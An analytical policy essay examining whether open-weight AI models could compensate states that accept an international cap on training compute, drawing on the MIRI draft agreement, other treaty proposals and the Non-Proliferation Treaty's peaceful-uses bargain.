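# Open AI models as compensation for states that accept a cap on training compute

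## What is the proposal?

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, to stop developers from building artificial superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting work on such systems. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States that joined would forbid training above the limit on their territory and admit inspectors to check.

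Few of those states build leading AI models. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), companies at the frontier were mainly in the United States and China as of January 2025, while firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. Every other country is a non-frontier state, meaning it has no developer near the leading edge of general-purpose AI. Its government can fairly object that it would be giving up its chance to catch up, and opening its data centres to foreigners, to manage a danger that others created.

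Under the proposal, a state that accepts a cap on training compute and its inspections would receive a standing right to capable models that developers train below the cap and release for anyone to download. Its ministries, universities and firms could run the models on their own machines and adapt them to local languages, and they would not need a foreign company's permission to keep doing so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

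Bargains of this kind are common in international law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which can be seen as deals in which rich countries share benefits and the Global South provides genetic resources or takes care over biosafety. Rich countries have a motive to share benefits because a biosafety failure abroad can affect them at home, and the same may be true of AI misuse. Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to widen international access to what AI produces. A state can share money, access to finished systems, or the resources that go into AI, such as chips and data. Open models are a form of access, and Dennis and colleagues note that a coalition could make access depend on compliance with safety rules.

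### Training compute, and why the drafts cap it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with the user's text to produce an answer. To train the model, a computer guesses the next fragment of a text, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where each step in the exponent means ten times as much, so 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times 10^22 FLOP.

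Total training compute is usually calculated in one of two ways. The first is to count operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which implies roughly 16 trillion fragments. The second is to multiply the number of chips by the time they run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, for the larger of two open models. An H100 can perform at most about 2×10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers now use, so that run used at most 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Chips run well below their peak speed in training. At a third of peak, the run would have used 5×10^24 FLOP, which is the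 estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

People fear what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit that directly. The proposal caps training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone can test the finished model, it may be too late to contain it. Compute can be checked earlier, since a developer has to plan for a certain number of chips and weeks, and an inspector can review that plan before the run begins.

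Training compute is a useful but imperfect stand-in for capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) justifies the measure by the link between training compute and results on standard tests, but that link is too loose to show negotiators where to set the limit. "Scaling laws" predict how much better a larger model will guess text. In a post explaining its choice of thresholds, MIRI points out that these laws assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly, and that skill at guessing text does not translate directly into any particular dangerous ability. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommends braking. The limit in the draft was therefore chosen out of caution, and could be too high or too low.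 This matters for the bargain because the same limit determines which models could be offered as a reward.

The draft sets a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, above which nobody may train a model, and a monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a run between the two would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The draft also limits post-training, the further training of a model after its first large run, to 10^23 FLOP. This limit is aimed mainly at existing models.

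These rules would also constrain states that have never had a frontier model. MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap costs around a million dollars, which a ministry or a mid-sized company in most countries could afford. The cap would forbid these states from doing larger runs that they could afford now, and their smaller projects would depend on the approval of two foreign powers.

### What inspectors would check

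An agreement of this kind works only if the parties can find out where the chips are and what they are running. Scher and colleagues would have each state move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size, so the rule would reach universities as well as large technology companies. The parties would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

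To check how the chips are used, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the declared sites. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. The figure of 16 chips follows from the thresholds. Running at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the cap of 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape the rules could cross the threshold but would struggle to reach the cap.

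Hidden chips make the cap hard to enforce. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would reach it in about twelve days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares detection methods and concludes that satellites reliably pick out facilities of about 10,000 H100s, which draw some ten megawatts and need conspicuous cooling plant. A facility of 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, a forbidden run would fit in an unremarkable building, and finding it would depend on sales records, electricity accounts, building permits and people willing to talk. The host government controls most of these. This is the best reason I can find in the technical literature for a coalition to want the cooperation of states with no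 AI industry, and so to compensate them for it.

### Open weights and hosted access

Developers let others use a model in one of two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's computers and users send it requests over the internet. The owner can refuse a request, keep records, raise the price or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

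The argument about the bargain depends mostly on two properties of open release. First, the developer cannot recall a released model, because copies exist on machines the developer does not control. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them open. They write that preventing people from using the released ones is not feasible, and their draft would only limit further training of them. Second, open release reaches everyone, so a government that refuses to sign can download the same file on the same day as one that signs.

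Open models appeal to receiving states because they cannot be recalled. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to put pressure on weaker ones. The owner of a hosted service could do this by switching it off during a quarrel, but nobody can switch off a copy on a ministry's own server. For the coalition, the impossibility of recall is a drawback. A member that takes the models and then leaves the agreement keeps them, and if a released model turns out to be dangerous, the release cannot be undone. An inducement is a benefit offered to a state so that it joins and keeps to the agreement, and it normally has to be excludable, meaning that the coalition can withhold it from states that stay out. Open models are weaker inducements because anyone can download them.

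### Known models on one scale

The table compares some well-known models with the limits. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues. The figure for gpt-oss-20B is a tenth of that for gpt-oss-120B, because OpenAI reports that the smaller model needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours. The other model figures come from Epoch AI.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or limit | Access at release |
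|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitored threshold in the MIRI draft | |
| about 5×10^23 | gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | open weights |
| 7×10^23 | Smallest Llama 3 model (Meta) | open weights |
| 10^24 | Compute cap in the MIRI draft | |
| 1×10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek, China) | open weights |
| 3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | open weights |
| 4×10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | open weights |
| 5×10^24 | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | open weights |
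| 10^25 | "Systemic risk" threshold in the EU's AI Act | |
| 2×10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | hosted |
| 4×10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | open weights |
| 5×10^26 | Grok-3 (xAI) | hosted |

The open models that made the strongest impression in 2025 exceed the cap. DeepSeek-V3 used three times the permitted compute and gpt-oss-120B five times. The agreement forbids anyone to train such models again, so DeepSeek-V3 would be a misleading sample of the reward. An offer of open models sounds generous because the best ones have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But the agreement leaves room only for models below the cap, such as gpt-oss-20B or the smallest Llama 3. Such models were once typical of open releases. A 2024 edition of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* put most of the large downloadable models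 it covered between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

Which models could be offered depends on the cap the parties choose. Koopmanschap and Barten list two drafts with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and one with 10^25. A cap of 10^25 would permit both DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, and a cap of 10^27 would permit every model in the table. A commenter on MIRI's post remarked that 10^24 is far below the thresholds in existing law. The European threshold also only brings extra duties, whereas the cap is a ban. With a cap of 10^24, the models on offer would be the least impressive, but the case for their safety should also be easiest to make.

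The scale is hard to apply when a developer publishes too little about a model, because outsiders often have to estimate its compute from its test results. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, which is right at the cap, was more than four times the true figure. For models near the cap, the parties would need inspectors' records.

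The other weakness is that a model's position on the scale does not determine what it can do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet reports that on coding and tool use it beats o3-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted reasoning models, and comes close to the newer o4-mini. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120B scores 139.6, about the same as GPT-5 nano, a small hosted model that OpenAI released the same week. Better algorithms and data let developers do more with the same compute each year, so a sub-cap model from the year an agreement takes effect could be considerably stronger than those in the table.

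### Two tests

The bargain has to offer developing states something they want. They might want models, but they might also want chips, money, skilled people or a say in the rules. A model's weights are of little use to a country that lacks the machines and electricity to run it. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing may be redundant where the market would spread the benefits anyway.

It is uncertain whether the released models will lack the abilities that the cap is meant to prevent or at least delay. If a model trained below the cap develops those abilities, open release gives them to every government and private group at once and cannot be reversed.

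Stronger models make the offer more attractive to the states that receive them, but harder to defend to anyone who wanted the cap in the first place. Weaker models are safer to release but give a government less reason to let inspectors in. There may be a range of models that are both attractive enough to states and safe enough to release, though this isn't guaranteed.

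## What do the draft AI agreements say about open models and compensation?

None of the draft treaties that would cap training compute promises open models to the states that join. The most detailed one, by Scher and colleagues, lets developers publish models trained under the cap and leaves earlier releases in use, but it doesn't require anyone to publish models. A joining state gets permission to own and use AI chips under inspection. Other drafts refer in general terms to spreading the benefits of AI, or offer other compensation.

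### What the MIRI agreement restricts

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 as fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and they call most of its numbers best guesses. Article IV sets the compute cap, a lower cap on post-training, and the threshold above which training is monitored. The agreement defines a "training run" as any process that adjusts a model's weights, so a university that downloads a model and adapts its weights is also conducting one.

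To approve a training run, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, gets supervised access to all the training data, and it can refuse the run if the developer holds some back. It can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It also passes what it learns to the United States and China, which run their own checks. A health ministry that wanted to train a medium-sized model on patient records would have to show those records to foreign staff. To protect the data, the draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data off the site and requires that access be logged.

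Under Article II, the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII then lets any party take "protective actions" against the project, which may include cyber sabotage, seizure of the chips or military strikes on the hardware. These are a last resort, and except in emergencies the parties try sanctions and similar pressure first. A ministry that trained an ordinary language model slightly above the cap would fall under the same presumption as a secret weapons programme, although any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

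Article IV also lets the Technical Body make exceptions for specific activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempted project might be allowed to exceed the cap under supervision, or might be presumed approved if it falls between the two thresholds. Article VIII, which restricts AI research, permits and encourages work on single applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling. These examples are all narrow, but the phrase "other activities" leaves room for a general language model in a language like Swahili or Bengali. Its developers would have to persuade the Director-General, and either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

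The agreement permits open release, since no article regulates the release of a finished model. But Article VIII forbids parties to publish prohibited research, which includes methods that would make training much more efficient. This should rarely hinder open release, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list. A developer could publish the weights of a model trained below the cap, and probably a description of how it trained the model, without revealing anything new.

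### Why released models stay in use

Arms control treaties have often made states give up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Observers can't confirm the destruction of a model file that thousands of people have copied onto their own machines, as they can when a ship is broken up. Their draft agreement regulates further training instead, because large-scale training needs many chips, which inspectors can look for.

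Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Without this rule, a developer could download a large open model and continue training it past the cap. The limit is about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would probably have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further on reasoning problems. The rough compute figures for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit.

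Ordinary adaptation would still be possible. Assuming the usual six operations per weight for each fragment of text, a developer could train the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 200 billion more fragments before reaching 10^22 FLOP and needing approval. Llama 3.1-405B could be trained on about 4 billion, or roughly three billion English words, which is a lot of text for teaching a model a country's laws or improving its grasp of a national language. The draft also sets its limits per run and has no rule for adding successive runs together, so a developer could do several in a row, a gap that negotiators would probably want to close.

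Besides infeasibility, part of the explanation is that Scher and colleagues did not think existing models, as of August 2025, were obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would mean more invasive inspections. Their judgement is more than a year old, and if states signed the same text today, models released since then would stay in circulation.

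Everyone would keep the larger open models from before the agreement, whether or not their government signed, so a new model under the cap would be a reward only if it were better than these or better suited to some purpose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so a model trained at the cap could roughly match one that used three times as much compute a year earlier. But the agreement also tries to stop that progress by restricting research, and the better this worked, the longer the old models would remain the best available.

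### What a joining state would get

The preamble of the draft by Scher and colleagues follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties affirmed that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties". In the corresponding passage, the draft's parties are "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". This is a weaker aim, since it protects what states already have and doesn't commit anyone to provide more. The commentary cites Articles I, III and VIII of the nuclear treaty as precedents but never mentions Article IV, on peaceful uses, which contains much of what the non-nuclear states received in return for their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

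The inducements are mostly in the articles on chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, the Technical Body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. It would also have to authorise any sale of other advanced chips to outsiders, a category broad enough to cover the processors in phones and laptops. Chip-making equipment is more restricted. Even a party needs the consent of both the United States and China to buy it, because that party might build up its own chip industry and then leave the agreement.

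Scher and colleagues describe being able to make and possess chips without provoking a response from other states as "a positive incentive to join the agreement". They compare it to the nuclear inspections that allow a country without nuclear weapons to run reactors. In their discussion of the strategic situation, they also suggest offering security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. No article of the draft agreement specifies who would provide this infrastructure, how much of it, or at what price.

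I would call most of this avoiding a penalty. Many countries can buy AI chips now, and joining would let them keep access that the agreement would otherwise take away. The threat of losing access may be quite effective, since few companies make the chips. Keeping access does little for a country that cannot afford them.

Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits. The parties may receive a summary of the results, but a party could use a model trained by someone else only with the owner's permission, so the article gives parties no standing right to models. An owner could grant access by publishing the weights, but that would also give access to non-parties. The commentary raises the possibility of barring non-parties from renting chips or using hosted models, but does not mention downloads.

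An appendix comes closer to sharing the benefits of AI. It sketches six stages, with the full agreement taking effect at the fourth. At the second, states would set up "pooled resource mechanisms" so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes. Scher and colleagues present these stages as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend them. Another appendix, on what governments could do now, treats open release as a hazard to be managed and includes working with China on standards for open-weight models in relation to biological and similar weapons.

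The word "compensation" does appear in the appendix on locating chips. Governments might buy chips from their owners, subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored facilities, or pay for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. For scientists who would lose their work, the commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful employment. Scher and colleagues considered how to compensate companies and individuals who would lose out, but not states that give up the chance to build a larger model.

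A state that leaves the agreement would lose its large chip clusters but might keep its open models. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must hand over those clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It must also be unable to deploy dangerous systems or "systems above the Agreement thresholds". If that phrase refers to the compute cap, the state could keep every model below the cap that it had downloaded. It could also keep running the small ones, because the monitoring rules don't cover clusters of up to 16 H100s.

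### Who would decide

In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would control the size of any model on offer. They are the initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and either can veto a decision of the Technical Body. They can also amend the agreement between themselves. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council is free to ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. The Director-General can also lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk. If a government joined in return for models trained at 10^24 FLOP, the limit could later be cut to 10^23 without that government having a vote.

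An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more generous on this point. It appeared among the online materials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Its compute limits are the same, but an International Superintelligence Agency would administer them. All parties would meet every year, with one vote each, to set policy and the budget. A council of 15 would oversee the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected from across the world's regions.

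The permanent members would have no veto on this council. Most decisions, including changes to the thresholds, need a simple majority, so the elected members could outvote the permanent ones. Exceptions to the training limits need a two-thirds majority, or ten of the fifteen votes. Some elected seats would go to countries with their own AI companies, so non-frontier states would not control the council, but they would have a real say in which models anyone could train.

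The two versions also handle developers' applications to train a model differently. In the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an application is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The agency keeps the details of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. In the November version, the developer needs written approval from inspectors representing both powers, and both powers receive the information, which is a considerable change for a country worried about foreign access to its data.

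The earlier draft also contains a small provision for benefits. Members could make voluntary contributions to safety research and to "capacity-building activities of member states including beneficial uses of safe AI", an arrangement loosely modelled on a network of training centres run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The clause does not mention open models, but the money could have paid for adapting them. The November version omits this provision, but it charges the regular budget to council members alone rather than to every party, and it adds the explicit permission for research on single applications.

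Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by saying that it reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states must consent. They expect the United States and China together to attract nearly all other countries. If they are right, the coalition has little need to compensate anyone. But they concede that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and countries with large economies or armies, would join only if it served their interests. They leave open who else might get a seat.

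I think this reasoning holds better for getting states to sign than for getting them to cooperate. The draft relies on domestic authorities to find the smaller chip clusters, using sales records, interviews and police powers. A government that signed under pressure could meet its formal duties while putting little effort into the search. Compensation might persuade it to try harder, though a seat on the council might do more than a free model would.

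### What the other proposals offer

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It is stricter on existing models than the MIRI agreement, because it would prohibit possessing, transferring and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. A university that had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 would have to delete it. Above a lower "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, both developers and users would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards. The open models gpt-oss-20B and the smallest Llama 3 are below the cap but far above this threshold, so a ministry could still download them but might need security measures, risk assessments or outside audits to run them. These duties would make open models less attractive, since much of their appeal is that people can use them without anyone's permission.

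Miotti and Wasil's treaty includes an article on benefits, under which the parties would collaborate in good faith on measures to ensure that the potential benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". The article obliges them to try, but it sets no deadline or budget and doesn't list what they must share. It also covers the whole world, so a state would not need to join to benefit. Countries with the most to share may dislike even this much, because the commitment is open-ended.

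Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that many would regulate models above a threshold without banning them. The thresholds range from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's work to 10^25 in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory. In Tolga Bilge's version, only the laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and not even the laboratory could exceed 2.5×10^25. Independent developers would then be limited to a tenth of the training compute that the MIRI agreement allows.

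Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the model, their information security and their internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development when the risks were unacceptable. The institutes the paper lists belonged at the time to the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so most non-frontier states would have no institute in the network at first. The paper reviews incentives as one of several processes an agreement would need, but global inequality is outside its scope.

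A conditional treaty would restrict non-frontier states less, because it would not rule out larger models. The case for compensating them would therefore be weaker. Developers could still publish models below the threshold. Above it, open release might conflict with the security audits, which check whether a company can protect its weights from theft.

Two other proposals state the exchange more explicitly. In *Chips for Peace*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe suggests a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home, stop harmful capabilities from spreading, and share benefits to compensate for the burdens of regulation. This is the principle behind the bargain, but O'Keefe does not tie it to the open release of models below a compute cap. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the main reward is access to advanced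 chips, which states could import only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

| How the text treats open models and benefits | Texts |
|---|---|
| Allows open release below its limit without promising it | Scher and colleagues; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies; Scholefield and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil, with duties on users |
| Offers joining states some other benefit | Scher and colleagues (supervised use of chips); If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (the same, with voluntary funds for capacity-building); Miotti and Wasil (an effort to spread benefits worldwide); *Chips for Peace* (benefits that offset the cost of regulation); *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (chip imports) |
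| Makes open release the stated compensation for accepting a cap | None |

The bargain therefore takes the cap from the MIRI agreement and its predecessors, and the idea of paying states for restraint from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposals such as O'Keefe's. It adds open release, which companies already do for their own reasons. No drafters have yet had to defend this combination, so there is no official version to criticise.

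Offering open models as compensation under the MIRI agreement would require changes to its articles, not just its preamble. The agreement would have to oblige someone to provide the models, and the companies that train them are not parties to it. Article XIII would need an exception to its rule on access. The simplest place for the new duty may be Article IV, which already requires developers to get approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could make publication a condition of that approval. But this would only work if developers still wanted to train such models without being able to sell exclusive access to them. If they did not, the governments that promised the models would have to pay for the training themselves. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, which they could easily afford.

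## How did the peaceful-uses bargain work in the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for offering open models in return for a compute cap. A few countries used foreign help with civilian nuclear technology to work towards a bomb, but most recipients did not. Researchers still disagree about how much this help influenced states' decisions to join.

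### What the articles exchange

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The first six articles contain the exchange between the two groups, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes them in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

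Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them. Under Article II, the other members agree not to accept, make or seek them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so the Article II states cannot build a bomb even for a civilian purpose such as digging canals.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all the nuclear material in its territory. Safeguards are accounts and inspections meant to reveal whether anyone is diverting material into weapons. The treaty doesn't require nuclear-weapon states to accept them. Members may export nuclear material and equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under safeguards, but the buyer doesn't have to be a member, so members could sell reactors to countries that refused to join.

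The peaceful-uses bargain is mostly in Article IV. Its first paragraph recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep to Articles I and II. In the second, they undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those in a position to do so must also help others develop peaceful uses, with consideration for "the developing areas of the world". The article sets no quantity, price or deadline, and a country that fails to get a reactor has no procedure for claiming one. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, by contrast, has a fund that pays developing countries' costs.

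The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues gives joining states a right to own and use chips under inspection, similar to the right in the first paragraph of Article IV. A promise of open models would belong with the second paragraph, but it would have to be more specific than Article IV to be worth much. For example, it could state how often a model must be released and who pays for it.

Article V promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but no explosion ever took place under it. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig harbours and free natural gas from rock. Members without nuclear weapons could not carry out the explosions themselves, so the nuclear-weapon states were to provide them at a charge that was "as low as possible" and excluded research and development. American interest faded in the 1970s.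 The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in the light of that ban.

Article V failed partly because a peaceful nuclear explosive is physically the same as a weapon. A promise of open models could fail in a similar way if governments came to think that models just below the cap were dangerous, because they would then stop wanting anyone to release them.

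Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, again with no deadline. Many non-nuclear states thought the exchange unfair from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the Argentines called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Non-frontier states could make the same complaint about a compute cap. But the cap in the MIRI draft would also bind the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons while they negotiate.

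The treaty also originally gave the non-nuclear states some leverage by requiring a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue. That conference extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so dissatisfied states can no longer bargain over its renewal. Under Article X, a state can still leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that joined an AI agreement in return for open models might therefore prefer a fixed term, with renewal depending on whether it had received the models.

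### From Atoms for Peace to technical cooperation

Nuclear assistance predates the treaty. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear materials from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store them and share them out for medicine, agriculture and electricity. American officials already knew that the civilian and military technologies overlapped. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US government commissioned in 1946, had concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful uses needed the same industry.

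The IAEA was founded in 1957. Brown's *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* (2012) describes its purpose as improving security by reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. Its two main tasks were inspecting civilian facilities and promoting peaceful uses. The large common stockpile that Eisenhower proposed did not materialise because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied many of them with small research reactors, and the Soviet Union did the same for its partners.

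The IAEA's own assistance goes through its technical cooperation programme, which pays for equipment, training and expert visits. States fund it mainly through voluntary contributions. Much of the work has little to do with electricity. Davenport, in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (2022), mentions assistance with food insecurity and public health. Other projects have supplied radiotherapy for cancer or used radiation to sterilise insect pests. Most developing countries have no nuclear power stations, so such projects are the part of the bargain they are most likely to have seen.

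In a 2018 speech, *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, the American official Christopher Ford presented the IAEA's technical cooperation programme as a benefit of the non-proliferation regime for the developing world. The programme has always been open to IAEA members that have not joined the treaty, including India, Pakistan and Israel. Politics also affects who receives projects. States whose foreign policy differs from Washington's tend to receive more when they sit on the agency's governing board or after they make significant nuclear concessions.

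### Did the assistance spread the bomb?

The best-known statistical case against nuclear assistance is political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers thought innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann advised suppliers to reconsider their willingness to help other countries' civilian programmes.

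In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower category, "sensitive" nuclear assistance. This means help with bomb design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that produce it. These plants either enrich uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that splits easily, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) summarise both lines of work as evidence that nuclear transfers can increase the risk of nuclear weapons spreading.

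In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving the IAEA's help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons, even though the agency also inspects. They point out that earlier studies had left out the IAEA's programme, although it is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Their result concerns a small part of the programme and gives no reason to worry about the agency's help for cancer clinics.

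The strongest reply is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller counts a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it is operating or building a power reactor, and as pursuing weapons if it has taken important steps towards acquiring them. His tables list 28 countries that had energy programmes and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seven of these inherited their reactors at independence, and four never finished building one. Another 17 countries pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009. The energy programme came first in only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan).

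The five make up about 15% of the 33 countries that had an energy programme without an earlier weapons programme. That share may be too high. Miller considers Iran a questionable case, because work on its reactor had stopped when the weapons programme began, and scholars doubt that Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. Using yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000, he finds that countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme, or to succeed if they started one. But with so few weapons programmes to study, a test of this kind could easily miss a moderate effect.

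Weapons programmes are also so rare that Fuhrmann's result implies only a small risk from any one recipient. If about 150 states existed in an average year, 17 new programmes in 56 years is a chance of roughly 0.2% per country per year. Even if assistance doubled or tripled that chance, nearly all recipients would never start one. But a small increase in the number of nuclear-armed states might still matter a great deal, so Fuhrmann's warning is compatible with the good behaviour of most recipients.

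Fuhrmann and Miller also measure different things. Miller's tables list Israel, Iraq and Egypt as countries that pursued weapons without an energy programme, because they had no power reactors. But Israel had research reactors from the United States and France, and Iraq and Egypt had them from the Soviet Union. Fuhrmann counts this kind of help. Both studies are consistent with the view that research reactors and training helped weapons programmes get started, while large power stations rarely did.

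Miller explains that power stations might even discourage a weapons programme because they need regular deliveries from foreign companies, are easy to watch, and usually come with inspections. Iraq, by contrast, built up its enrichment work in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme there, partly because it assumed that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor.

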